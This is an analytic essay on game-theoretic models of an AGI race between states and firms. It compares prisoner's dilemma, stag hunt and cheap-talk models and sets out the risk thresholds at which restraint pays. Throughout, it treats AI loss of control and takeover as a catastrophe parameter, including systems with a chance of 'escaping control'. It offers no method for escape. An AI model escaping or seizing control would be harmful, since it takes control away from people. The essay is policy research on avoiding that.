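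The factor 1 − *p* appears because AGI arrives only once. In an ordinary repeated game, a country that cheats can be punished in the next round. Here there is a 1 − *p* chance that AGI arrives in the same round as the cheating, and then nobody can punish it. *c* has to exceed 1 if that chance is 50%, and 1.8 if it is 90%, at which point the threat of punishment barely changes the one-shot game. A round is best thought of as the time a country needs to notice that its rival has sped up and respond, so 1 − *p* is the chance that AGI arrives within that time.

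Abraham and colleagues keep *p* fixed, but say that it may change as knowledge builds up. If AGI gets more likely with every round, *p* falls, and the threat gets weaker as the stakes become more immediate. With *c* at 1, the threat fails once *p* drops below one half. If two governments could foresee that moment, they would race before it came. Knowing that both would race in the next round anyway, neither would have any future restraint to protect, so they would race in this one, and by the same reasoning in the one before. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive might prevent this. With *c* at 3 the problem doesn't arise, because even in the last round neither country would want to race alone.

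Exposure has a useful side here. A threat to race forever is only believable if racing is the best response to a rival that races, and it is, because the shared cost leaves exposure in place. (Abraham and colleagues assume this in a footnote.)

Their model makes restraint easier to sustain in one way, because a country's chance of coming first depends only on the choices made in the round when AGI arrives. A country caught cheating therefore keeps no lead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let progress accumulate. They model two firms, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of a safety threshold that advances at a steady rate. If each firm can see the other's progress immediately, and a mutual race is a credible punishment, restraint can last whenever both firms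 prefer it to that race. This matches the RAND condition when *p* is close to 1 and interim returns are equal, because *c* then only has to be above zero.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, as it might inside an AI company before a new system goes on sale. A firm that speeds up in secret builds a lead during that time and keeps it, because by the end of the delay both firms are racing at full speed. At moderate levels of risk, both firms hold back only if the delay is short enough.

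The interim returns are harder to judge. When *p* is very high, restraint depends almost entirely on whether *r*(CC) is larger than *r*(DD), that is, whether two careful countries earn more from AI while they wait than two racing ones. They might, if racing leads to wasteful spending. But faster development probably also brings better products and more revenue in the short run, and if so, a long wait would make restraint harder to maintain. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper on the United States and China, gets a less hopeful result from repetition. Root starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which both countries end up sabotaging each other, and finds that repeating the game strengthens their incentives to compete. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding existential and systemic risks that accumulate.

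### Is one racer as dangerous as two?

The shared cost *c* cancels only if it is the same whether one country races or both do, an assumption that Abraham and colleagues note could be changed. If a second racer adds a cost *e*, only DD gets worse. Temptation is still *G* − *c*, but exposure becomes *G* − *e*, and the trust threshold in a stag hunt becomes (*G* − *e*)/(*c* − *e*).

When *c* is 3, an *e* of 1 lowers the threshold from 67% to 50%. If *e* is more than 2, exposure is negative and the stag hunt becomes Harmony. When *c* is 1, the temptation is still positive, so an *e* of 3 produces Chicken instead. The payoffs are then 7 for racing alone, 6 for mutual restraint, 3 for holding back alone and 2 for a mutual race.

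The size of *e* depends on how the danger arises. Abraham and colleagues assume that only one country develops AGI, so only one system could escape control. Suppose instead that each racer builds its own system, that each system has an independent 10% chance of escaping control, and that an escape would lower everyone's payoff by 30. One racer then creates an expected loss of 3. Two racers create a 19% chance of at least one escape and an expected loss of 5.7, so *e* is 2.7, which is enough to remove exposure entirely. If the risks were independent like this, the fear of being left behind would be a much weaker reason to race than it is in the RAND model.

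Even if only one system is ever built, a second racer may make that system more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the same resources among more firms raises both total speed and the risk of catastrophe, because each firm puts more into speed. Countries face similar pressure. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, adds that the contest itself could end in catastrophe before anyone has AGI, just as passengers fighting over a steering wheel can crash the car.

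The difference between one racer and two may also come from a lone racer being safer. Aschenbrenner, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leading country can use part of its lead to work on safety. Suppose a mutual race lowers payoffs by 3, but a lone racer lowers them by only 1. Exposure falls to zero, as critics of racing would like, but the temptation rises from −1 to 1, and the game is on the border between a prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. A government that thinks two racers are more dangerous than one will therefore still want to be the one that races, unless it also thinks racing alone is dangerous.

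Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would use its lead this way, because they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. That is a reason to expect great harm if the United States races alone, but it would deter the administration only if the administration expected that harm too.

### What if the careful country comes first?

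Abraham and colleagues also subtract *c* whenever either country races, even if the careful country reaches AGI first. This is odd because they say careful development produces a less risky kind of AGI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the risk depend on how safely the winner built its system.

Putting that idea into the RAND model changes both temptation and exposure. If only one country races, it wins with probability 1 − *x*, so the expected shared cost is (1 − *x*)*c*. Temptation becomes *G* − (1 − *x*)*c* and exposure becomes *G* − *xc*. In the example, the stag hunt now begins when *c* passes 2.67 instead of 2. At a *c* of 3, the trust threshold is 83%, up from 67%, because racing alone is now only slightly worse than mutual restraint. At a *c* of 5, the threshold is 30%, down from 40%, and at 8 exposure falls to zero. Above that,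 a state prefers to hold back even against a racer, because it might still win and spare everyone the riskier system. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that a state will hold back against a racing rival if it thinks losing control would be bad enough.

This works only for a country that slows down without dropping out. If it stops altogether, *x* is zero, the racer is certain to win, and exposure returns to *G*. It also works only if the loser gives up. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the country that came second might still build its own system, and if it did so recklessly, the careful winner would have prevented nothing.

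### What the shared cost contains

Loss of control is only one part of *c*. Abraham and colleagues also include misuse, such as non-experts making new weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers that leads to war. These dangers don't all arise in the same outcomes, and only the harm a state would suffer if it raced alone reduces its temptation to do so. If *c* is 3, and 1 of that comes from a risk of war that exists only while both countries are racing, then a lone racer faces a harm of 2. That equals *G*, so the game is no longer a stag hunt.

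A lone racer might also provoke a war if its rival attacked to stop it from pulling ahead. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, but they think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. War therefore probably adds something to the cost of racing alone, though less than it adds to the cost of a mutual race, so not all of *c* should be attributed to loss of control.

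Careful development also carries some risk, though the RAND model sets it at zero. The countries' incentives therefore depend on how much more dangerous racing is. If the danger subtracts 3 from a country's payoff when it races and 1.5 when it develops carefully, mutual restraint is worth 4.5 and racing alone is worth 5, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma again. Someone who thinks AGI would be about as dangerous at any speed could be far more worried than most people and still conclude that a slowdown isn't worth defending, because, on that view, only an agreement not to build AGI would help.

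Stricter restraint removes more of the danger but also raises the value of a head start. In the example, a country that slows down a little might keep a 45% chance of coming first against a racing rival, which makes *G* 0.4, while a country that stops has no chance, which makes *G* 4. Stopping therefore has to avoid about ten times as much danger as slowing down does to keep a country from racing alone, and even more if we count the benefits of AGI that both countries would give up if neither built it.

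Abraham and colleagues also treat the danger and the prize as independent. If more powerful AI multiplied *A*, *B* and *c* by the same factor, *G* would grow by that factor too, and the trust threshold *G*/*c* would not change. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat a great power would also be hard for its developers to control, but that alone does not show that the game is a stag hunt, because the danger has to be large compared with the advantage of being first. Anything that reduces the danger without changing that advantage, including successful safety research, moves the countries back toward a prisoner's dilemma, although it also makes a race less deadly.

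*G* can also change. Abraham and colleagues suggest that a racing country might have minor accidents, which could cause a public backlash that slows it down. If this raised the careful country's chance of coming first from 25% to 40%, *G* would fall from 2 to 0.8, and a shared cost of 1 would be enough for a stag hunt. If coming second were better than coming first, perhaps because a follower can copy the leader's work cheaply, *G* would be negative and neither country would have any reason to race.

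Finally, both countries in the model agree on how large *c* is. If one government estimates *c* at 3 and the other at 1, the second will race no matter what the first does, and if the first knows this, it will race too.

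## How large must the risk be before holding back is the best reply?

In published models, the risk must reach somewhere between about 1% and 50% before holding back is the best reply. Most of that range comes from different assumptions about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be, and some comes from different assumptions about what happens when both states hold back. The threshold also depends on what the rival does. The prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt when the risk becomes high enough to make holding back the best reply to a rival that holds back. Holding back becomes the best reply to a rival that races only at a much higher risk, if at all.

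### If holding back means that nobody builds

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has the simplest model. Two states each choose whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, both get 0. The first to build it wins, because its system can defeat or prevent any later one. If both build, each has a 50% chance of winning. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets *V* and the loser gets −*V*, because the winner's gain is taken from the loser. With probability *p* the winner loses control, and both states get *D*, a large negative number.

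| Outcome | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Both hold back (CC) | 0 |
| Races alone (DC) | (1 − *p*)*V* − *p*\|*D*\| |
| Both race (DD) | −*p*\|*D*\| |
| Holds back alone (CD) | −(1 − *p*)*V* − *p*\|*D*\| |

Here |*D*| is the size of *D* without its minus sign. Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint when *p*|*D*| is larger than (1 − *p*)*V*, which happens when

***p* > *V* ÷ (*V* + |*D*|)**

If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the game is a stag hunt once the risk passes 10%. If it would be ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement whom the essay quotes, argued that deterrence cannot work for AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash reasoned that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but building AGI and using it are the same act, so the loser cannot retaliate.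 The formula gives a threshold of at least 50% only for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be no worse than winning would be good.

The loser's payoff doesn't appear in the formula because a state that builds while its rival holds back can win or lose control, but it can't be beaten. Fear of defeat, however strong, therefore can't turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. It does increase exposure, and so the amount of trust the state needs. Suppose |*D*| is nine times *V*, the risk is 20%, and the loss from defeat equals *V*. A state should then hold back if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If the loss from defeat were five times *V*, it would have to be 71% sure.

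A risk just above the boundary doesn't help much either. At 11%, a state in this example would still need to be 90% sure that its rival would hold back, and this trust threshold drops below 50% only when the risk passes 18%.

The essay estimates that a catastrophe would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good, and notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more. But the ratio depends on who is judging. One reader replied that for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who thought that way might put *V* close to |*D*|, which would move the boundary toward 50%.

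If the losing state would share in such benefits, the game could even be Deadlock, in which both states prefer a mutual race to a mutual halt. If losing did a state no harm and a catastrophe were still nine times as bad as winning is good, both would have this preference at any risk below about 5%.

### If both slow down and one still wins

Roussel and colleagues also let two states choose between racing and pausing, but in their model somebody builds superintelligence even if both pause. Pausing means building it with maximum safety, and they call this a moratorium, although it works more like a slowdown. They set the value of a safe win at 1. A state that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage: 0 if coming second is just as good, 1 if the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control, both get −*C*. State *i*'s expected payoff against rival *j* is

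**P(win) × [*s*ᵢ − (1 − *s*ᵢ)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s*ⱼ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ⱼ)*C*]**

The safety level *s* is the chance that a winner keeps control of its system. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

A state's chance of winning depends on the capability gap between the two states and on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Two equal states that choose the same speed each have a 50% chance. Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by *e* to the power *B*, where *B* is (1 − *s*)/σ. With σ at 0.1, this raises the racer's chance from 50% to 82% and lowers the careful state's to 18%.

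Let *q* be the chance that the rival would win if both went at the same speed. A state does best to hold back against a rival that holds back when

***C* ≥ [*W* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × (1 − *e*⁻ᴮ) × *q* − 1**

and against a rival that races when

***C* ≥ [*sW* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × (*e*ᴮ − 1) × *q* − 1**

Each state has its own *q*, which makes four thresholds. Roussel and colleagues use them to define four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both states to race. Trust is the stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both states hold back, and in Subversion, the leading state holds back while the trailing state races.

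If the states are equally capable, they share the same two thresholds. With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the states race when *C* is below about 1.6, are in a stag hunt from there up to about 8.9, and hold back whatever the other does above that. The payoffs at a few values of *C* show how the game changes:

| *C* | CC | DC | DD | CD | Game | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma | none |
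| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.06 | Stag hunt | 79% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.31 | Stag hunt | 31% |
| 8 | 0.50 | −0.29 | −0.78 | −0.80 | Stag hunt | 3% |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony | 0% |

These values of *C* can't be compared directly with "nine times as bad", because the scales differ. *C* measures how far a catastrophe falls below total defeat, in units of the distance between defeat and victory. In the essay's model that distance is 2*V*, and a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good lies 8*V* below defeat, so it corresponds to a *C* of 4. At a 15% risk, the trust threshold is 63% with the essay's payoffs and 31% with those of Roussel and colleagues. The thresholds differ mostly because a careful state in their model keeps an 18% chance of winning, so it loses less by holding back alone.

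The models also differ on whether fear of defeat can cause a prisoner's dilemma. It can in this model, because two equal states that both slow down each still have a 50% chance of losing, and a state that races instead cuts its chance to 18%. The more a state fears losing, the stronger its incentive to race. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, so that a loser keeps 30% of what a safe winner gets, the limits of the stag hunt drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Fear of defeat has the same effect in the RAND model, where one state also always comes first. After a full halt neither state can lose, so fear of defeat gives a state no reason to break the agreement unless it thinks its rival will.

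It is unclear how large *W* is. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which would put *W* at 1. They also mention analysts who think that espionage would soon wipe out any lead. States might be able to lower *W* on purpose. In Tan's model, an agreement that gave the second state a quarter of the prize would double the value AGI must reach before either state rushes to deploy it.

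More uncertainty about how to build superintelligence also favors restraint. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, racing raises an equal state's chance of winning to only 68%. The game then becomes a stag hunt at a *C* of about 0.8 and Harmony at about 2.2.

Inequality between the states is worse for the stag hunt. Suppose one state would win 73% of the time if both went at the same speed. It could raise that to 92% by racing alone, while its rival could raise its own chance from 27% to 62% by doing the same. The state behind gains more from racing, so it takes a worse catastrophe to deter it, and the game is a stag hunt only when *C* is between 2.8 and 4.3. Once the leader's chance at equal speed passes about 79%, no value of *C* produces a stag hunt. If that chance is 88%, both states race when *C* is below 1.4 and both hold back when it is above 3.6. In between, the leader holds back because it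 will probably win anyway, and the other state races because it has little to lose. Assurances from the leader wouldn't help there, because the state behind would race even if it believed them.

### Is 15% the right risk?

The thresholds depend heavily on the 15% figure, which the evidence supports only loosely. Roussel and colleagues cite median forecasts of human extinction, which are often around 5%, a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of very bad outcomes, and an older survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. They choose a number within that range. But the researchers were forecasting how advanced AI will turn out, while the model requires an estimate of how much racing adds to the danger.

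Like the RAND model, this one assumes that a slowdown removes all the danger. If it only reduced the risk from 15% to 10%, the game would become a stag hunt at a *C* of about 6 instead of 1.6, given equal states, *W* at 1 and the same gain in speed from racing. On the essay's scale, a catastrophe would have to be about thirteen times as bad as winning is good.

*Against racing to AGI* rejects the case for racing, but it sets out a serious argument that a slowdown would achieve only a little. Alignment researchers learn by studying powerful systems and may come to rely on them to do the research, so slowing AI down would also slow alignment research.

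Changing the 15% risk also changes how much speed a racer gains. At a risk of 5%, the stag hunt runs from a *C* of 2.9 to 5.2, and at 30% it runs from 0.6 to 21.3. More risk gives a state more reason to join a mutual slowdown, but it also makes the state less willing to hold back against a racer, because a rival that takes bigger risks is assumed to go faster and so is harder to beat. If the risk were 5% but racing still gave as much extra speed as it does at 15%, the stag hunt would begin only at 6.8. A state's decision therefore depends on how much speed it gains for each extra point of risk, which surveys about doom don't measure.

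Fudenberg and Koh also find three zones, though their model doesn't use a fixed percentage. In one of their examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. They summarize the danger as the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as attractive as it is under the actual danger. If that rate is below 0.5, restraint cannot last. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and restraint are equilibria. Above 1, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader facing a racing rival would do better to slow down for a while.

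At a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, earns only about 1.5% less than one that races from the start. So a state may lose very little by testing whether its rival will reciprocate, at least near the upper limit.

They also find that faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain. Such progress makes racing less dangerous and so more attractive, but it also lets a careful firm grow faster, and in their model the second effect is larger. The simpler models leave out the second effect, so in those models safer AI only makes racing more attractive.

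### Do the reasons for racing also make it dangerous?

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the case for racing and argue, without estimating the risk, that these assumptions already make racing a mistake. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are well informed and care most about their own survival, a view that international relations scholars call defensive realism.

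They reason that an advantage can be decisive only if it arrives quickly, because if AI improved gradually, other states would keep up, or would see what was coming and intervene. A system that overtakes every army and every other AI system must therefore improve extremely fast, perhaps by automating AI research, leaving its developers little time to check whether their methods of control still work. Such rapid improvement makes a loss of control more likely as well as more severe.

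A decisive advantage would create two other dangers for the state that seeks it. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack data centers and chip factories first, hoping to keep the war limited. If the rival could steal the research instead, it would have less need to attack, but the leader would gain nothing from the race. The second danger is domestic, because whoever controlled the AI system would have as great an advantage over other citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much easier, so that an American project meant to defend democracy could end it.

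All of this lowers the payoff for racing alone, and Katzke and Futerman write that a "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough to make both states prefer restraint. In the essay's formula, the value of victory, *V*, is zero for a state that cares only about survival and faces no threat, because winning gains it nothing. Any risk at all then makes mutual restraint better. If a state values victory for its own sake, the risk has to exceed a threshold, and a "non-negligible" risk may not be enough.

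Their own example shows how a state that only wants to survive might still race. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it would have a 10% chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it doesn't go ahead, there is a 20% chance that China will. That would end in either a loss of control or Chinese dominance, which the United States considers equally bad. It prefers a 10% chance of disaster to a 20% chance, so it builds.

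This is still a stag hunt, because if the United States were sure that China would not build, building would carry a 10% chance of disaster and holding back would carry none. Its trust threshold is 90%, but it is only 80% sure. However, the example assumes that the United States places no value on winning. If victory were even one-eighth as good as disaster is bad, the United States would build even if it were certain that China would not, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

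Katzke and Futerman's payoff table seems to contain a slip. By convention, the first number in each cell belongs to the player choosing the row. Read that way, a state gets 2 if it holds back alone and 0 if it races alone. Holding back would then be better whatever the rival did, since the state would get 10 rather than 0 if the rival held back, and 2 rather than 1 if the rival raced. That would make the game Harmony. But the text says that a state should race if its rival does, so they probably meant the 2 and the 0 to be the other way round, which gives the stag hunt they describe.

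### If states want to be ahead

The assumption that states want only to be safe is probably the weakest part of this argument. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the AI race as a contest in which each country's security is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's. Safety work slows a country down, so a country that does more of it becomes less secure. Each country therefore cuts safety work to the minimum, whatever the other does. They argue that governments see domination by a rival as an immediate danger and misalignment as a later one.

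To see what this assumes, suppose a country's capability is 2 if it races and 1 if it holds back. Racing then always adds 1 to its security, whatever its rival does, so temptation and exposure are both 1. But the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if both countries also prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, which here requires ψ to be above 1, meaning that a country minds its rival's progress more than it values its own. If ψ is below 1, the game is Deadlock.

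The formula also has no term for catastrophe. Suppose that, as in the RAND model, both countries lose *c* if either one races. Temptation becomes 1 − *c*, and when *c* is above 1 the game is a stag hunt. So a country that cares about relative capability may still hold back, provided it also cares about being destroyed.

A country that cared only about its lead would see a catastrophe that destroyed both countries as a tie, no worse than mutual restraint. It would race at any risk short of certainty, because only winning and losing would matter to it. No government openly takes this view, but one that thinks about the balance of power every day and about loss of control only now and then could behave in much the same way.

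The more common view is that defeat would be about as bad as extinction. In the essay's model, this doesn't change how large the risk must be before holding back can be the best reply, but it means a state must be much surer that its rival will hold back too. If the risk is 20%, and defeat and catastrophe are both nine times as bad as winning is good, the state would have to be 80% sure instead of 44%.

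In the model of Roussel and colleagues, believing that defeat is as bad as extinction does greatly raise the risk at which holding back becomes the best reply. Two equal states that slow down each face a 50% chance of defeat, so racing alone is better for a state with this belief as long as it offers more than a 50% chance of a safe win. If the state has an 82% chance of coming first, racing alone remains better until the risk of losing control reaches 39%. A government with this view of defeat should therefore be more willing to accept a complete halt than a slowdown, as long as it trusts the halt to hold, because a slowdown still leaves it with a 50% chance of defeat.

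Whether defeat is comparable to extinction is partly a question of values. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Someone who agrees with Compton would put *C* very high, while someone who thinks a Chinese or American victory would mean permanent tyranny might put it near zero.

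Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models a race where each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. A successful project is worth 1 to the team that built it, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

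Each team cuts safety until the extra chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra danger, so the risk is a result of the race rather than an input to it. Suppose there are two teams, neither knows its own capability or its rival's, and skill matters about as much as risk-taking. The chance of disaster is then 50% with an enmity of 1 and zero with an enmity of one half. If the teams know their capabilities, the chance is 67%, because a leader with a close rival gives up safety to stay ahead.

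Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Roussel and colleagues say they found the Trust and Subversion worlds because they replaced the sliding scale of safety with a choice between two policies and let a catastrophe be worse than defeat. But in Armstrong's model a disaster is already worse than defeat whenever enmity is below 1, so the choice between two policies probably explains most of the difference in results.

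### Companies, elections and third countries

These models treat each country as a single player with a single set of preferences, but private companies build most advanced AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster, and they note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to everyone else. A company that saw extinction mainly as the end of its business might think it about as bad as winning is good. It would then race alone at any risk below 50%, even if its government would stop at 10%. The same could be true of a leader who expected to control the system personally, because the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman count as a harm to the country would benefit that leader.

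Elections can also make a government's interests differ from its country's. Roussel and colleagues note that an American governing party faces voters every four years, which may lead it to choose policies that help the party now and hurt the country later. A slowdown reduces growth before the next election, while the catastrophe it prevents might have come years later, under another government. But voters who feared AI enough could push the government to slow down.

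Adding competitors usually makes things worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. Extra teams can reduce the danger when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then likely to be skilled enough not to cut corners. A stag hunt also becomes harder with more hunters. A state that is 80% sure that each of three rivals will hold back, and thinks they decide independently, is only 51% sure that all three will.

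A third country could undo the stag hunt between the first two. In the essay's model, if the risk is 15% and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the United States and China would both prefer a mutual halt to racing alone. But suppose that if they both stopped, another country might build superintelligence with the same risk of losing control, and that either of them could beat it by racing. If the chance that the other country would build it is above about 23%, each would prefer racing alone to a mutual halt, and the two are back in a prisoner's dilemma even though neither has become more hostile to the other.

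## If the race is a stag hunt, will states hold back?

States will not necessarily hold back, because a mutual race is also an equilibrium of a stag hunt. In laboratory stag hunts, people hold back more often when the trust threshold is low, but groups with identical payoffs sometimes settle on opposite outcomes. Theorists have also shown that a small doubt can make everyone race, and they disagree about how much talking helps.

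### What people do in the laboratory

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 participants. Everyone played at least eight rounds, with changing partners they could not talk to. In the two games with a trust threshold of 33%, about 90% of people held back in the first round and nearly everyone did by the eighth. In three experiments that used the same game with a threshold of 80%, the share who held back fell from 41% to 13%. In a game with a threshold of 87.5%, about half held back at first, and nobody did by the eighth round.

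People can hold back at different rates even when the threshold is the same. Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001), whose experiment is one of the eight, ran three games, all with a threshold of 80%. In the eighth round, 55% of people held back in one game and 31% in another. The games differed in how much a player gained by choosing the better response to the partner. A follow-up, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, separated this gain from the riskiness of each choice, meaning how widely its payoff varies. Changing the relative riskiness had a large effect, but changing the gain alone had none.

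Dal Bó and colleagues then ran their own experiment with a wider range of payoffs. In the main version, 70 students each made a choice in 16 stag hunts at once, for 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. Mutual restraint always paid 90 points and a mutual race 60, and only the other two payoffs varied. At the end, each student was paid for one randomly chosen game, at $35 per 100 points. These are six of the 16 games:

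| Races alone (DC) | Holds back alone (CD) | Trust threshold | Held back in round 1 | Held back in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 30 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 10 | 67% | 44% | 10% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

Restraint mostly fell as the threshold rose, and the differences grew with experience. The exception was the game with the 80% threshold, where people held back more often than in the game with the 47% threshold, probably because someone who held back alone still got 40 points. By the last round, an extra point of exposure reduced restraint nearly twice as much as an extra point of CC minus DC increased it. That fits Jervis's view that fear of being exploited matters most.

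Two of these thresholds also appeared in the RAND example, where a shared loss of 3 gave 67% and a shared loss of 5 gave 40%. If governments behaved like these students, restraint would be common only with the larger loss, although both losses produce a stag hunt. Even when 74% of people hold back, both members hold back in only about 55% of randomly matched pairs.

Groups also diverged. In a game with a threshold of 43%, more than 90% of one group ended up holding back, but less than 20% of another did. Risk aversion doesn't seem to have caused the failures, because people behaved almost identically when the experimenters paid them in lottery tickets, a method meant to make them risk-neutral.

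The other games people were playing mattered more. When new participants played only a game with a threshold of 62%, restraint rose with experience to a high level. Among students who played it alongside 15 other games, restraint fell from 47% to 20%. In the first round, at least, people were more likely to hold back in a game if the games next to it on the screen had low thresholds. The United States and China deal with each other over trade, Taiwan and much else, so how those disputes go could plausibly affect what each expects of the other on AI.

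### How a small doubt spreads

Everyone in these experiments knew the payoffs. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) ask what happens when states are slightly unsure which game they are in. In their model, the game is a stag hunt if the offense-defense balance favors defense, and a prisoner's dilemma otherwise. Each country has its own estimate of the balance, which may be slightly wrong, and can't see the other's.

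Suppose that a balance above zero means a stag hunt, and that each country knows its rival's reading is within 1 of its own and equally likely to be anywhere in that range. In the stag hunt, let mutual restraint be worth 5, racing alone 4, a mutual race 3 and holding back alone 0, so that the trust threshold is 75%. Restraint then unravels as follows:

1. A country with a reading below −1 is certain that it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races.
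2. A country with a reading of −0.6 thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival's reading is below −1. It can be at most 70% sure that the rival will hold back, which is less than 75%, so it races too. The same is true of every reading below −0.5.
3. Since countries with readings below −0.5 race, a country needs to be 75% sure that its rival's reading is above −0.5. It can only be that sure if its own reading is at least 0.
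4. Now every country with a reading below 0 races, which raises the lowest safe reading to 0.5, then to 1, then to 1.5, and so on without end.

So a country with a reading of 10 races as well. The country is certain that the game is a stag hunt, that its rival is certain of this too, and that its rival knows the country is certain. But the certainty runs out somewhere further along this chain, which is enough to make the country race.

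A shorter argument starts by supposing that countries hold back at some readings. A country with the lowest of these readings thinks its rival's reading is as likely to be lower as higher. If it is lower, the rival races. The country can therefore be at most 50% sure that its rival will hold back, which isn't enough when the threshold is 75%, so it would race, which contradicts the assumption.

This argument fails if the threshold is below 50%. In Acharya and Ramsay's example with a threshold of 33%, countries can hold back as long as their readings are more than about 2.2 times the largest possible error. For AI, then, a risk just large enough to create a stag hunt may not be large enough for states to hold back despite small doubts. In the RAND model, for example, the shared harm from racing would have to be more than twice the value of a head start, not just larger than it.

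No government reasons through an endless series of steps, and Acharya and Ramsay treat the chain as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how their counterparts see them. The unraveling can start only if some possible reading would convince a country that it is in a prisoner's dilemma. AI meets this condition, because a government could conclude that the risk of losing control is small enough to make racing alone worthwhile.

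### When talking helps

Talk may not help in a stag hunt. Even a state that intends to race usually wants its rival to hold back, so it has a reason to promise restraint. Game theorists call statements "cheap talk" if they are not binding and don't directly affect anyone's payoffs.

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) finds that cheap talk can nevertheless work very well. In its model, governments are uncertain about their rival rather than about the offense-defense balance. Two governments decide whether to build new weapons, and each knows its own cost of building, which might be political or moral as well as financial, but not the other's. A few governments have such low costs that they would build even if they were sure their rival wouldn't.

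Without talk, these few can start an arms race. Suppose, for example, that governments' costs of building are spread evenly between 0 and 8, that being the only unarmed side loses 10, and that being the only armed side gains 0.08. Then 1% of governments build whatever their rival does. Governments with slightly higher costs also build because they face a 1% chance of an armed rival, which raises the total to 2.2%. That higher risk leads governments with somewhat higher costs to build too, and the share rises to 3.8%, then 5.7%. After 14 steps every government builds, although all of them, even the aggressive 1%, would have been better off if nobody had.

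The fear spreads only if there are enough governments at every level of cost. If 1% were aggressive and nearly all the others had costs of at least 4, a 1% chance of losing 10 wouldn't be enough to make them build, and the fear would spread no further.

Talk can break the chain in the same place. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström construct, each government announces that it is either a "dove" or a "hawk":

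- Governments with high costs, who are the great majority, say "dove" and mean it.
- The most aggressive governments also say "dove", because they want to arm against an unarmed rival.
- Governments in between say "hawk". They care most about matching what the rival does, and after this message they know what that will be.

If both say "hawk", neither builds, because each has shown that it isn't one of the most aggressive. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", neither is one of the governments in between, since those say "hawk". An ordinary government then has only the rare aggressive one to fear, so it holds back. When aggressive governments are rare enough, talk reduces the chance of an arms race from 100% to nearly zero.

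A government that trusts a rival that seems dovish will occasionally be exploited. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval agreement, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one. Hitler did not intend to respect it. They think both sides may have been sincere doves in the 1963 test ban treaty.

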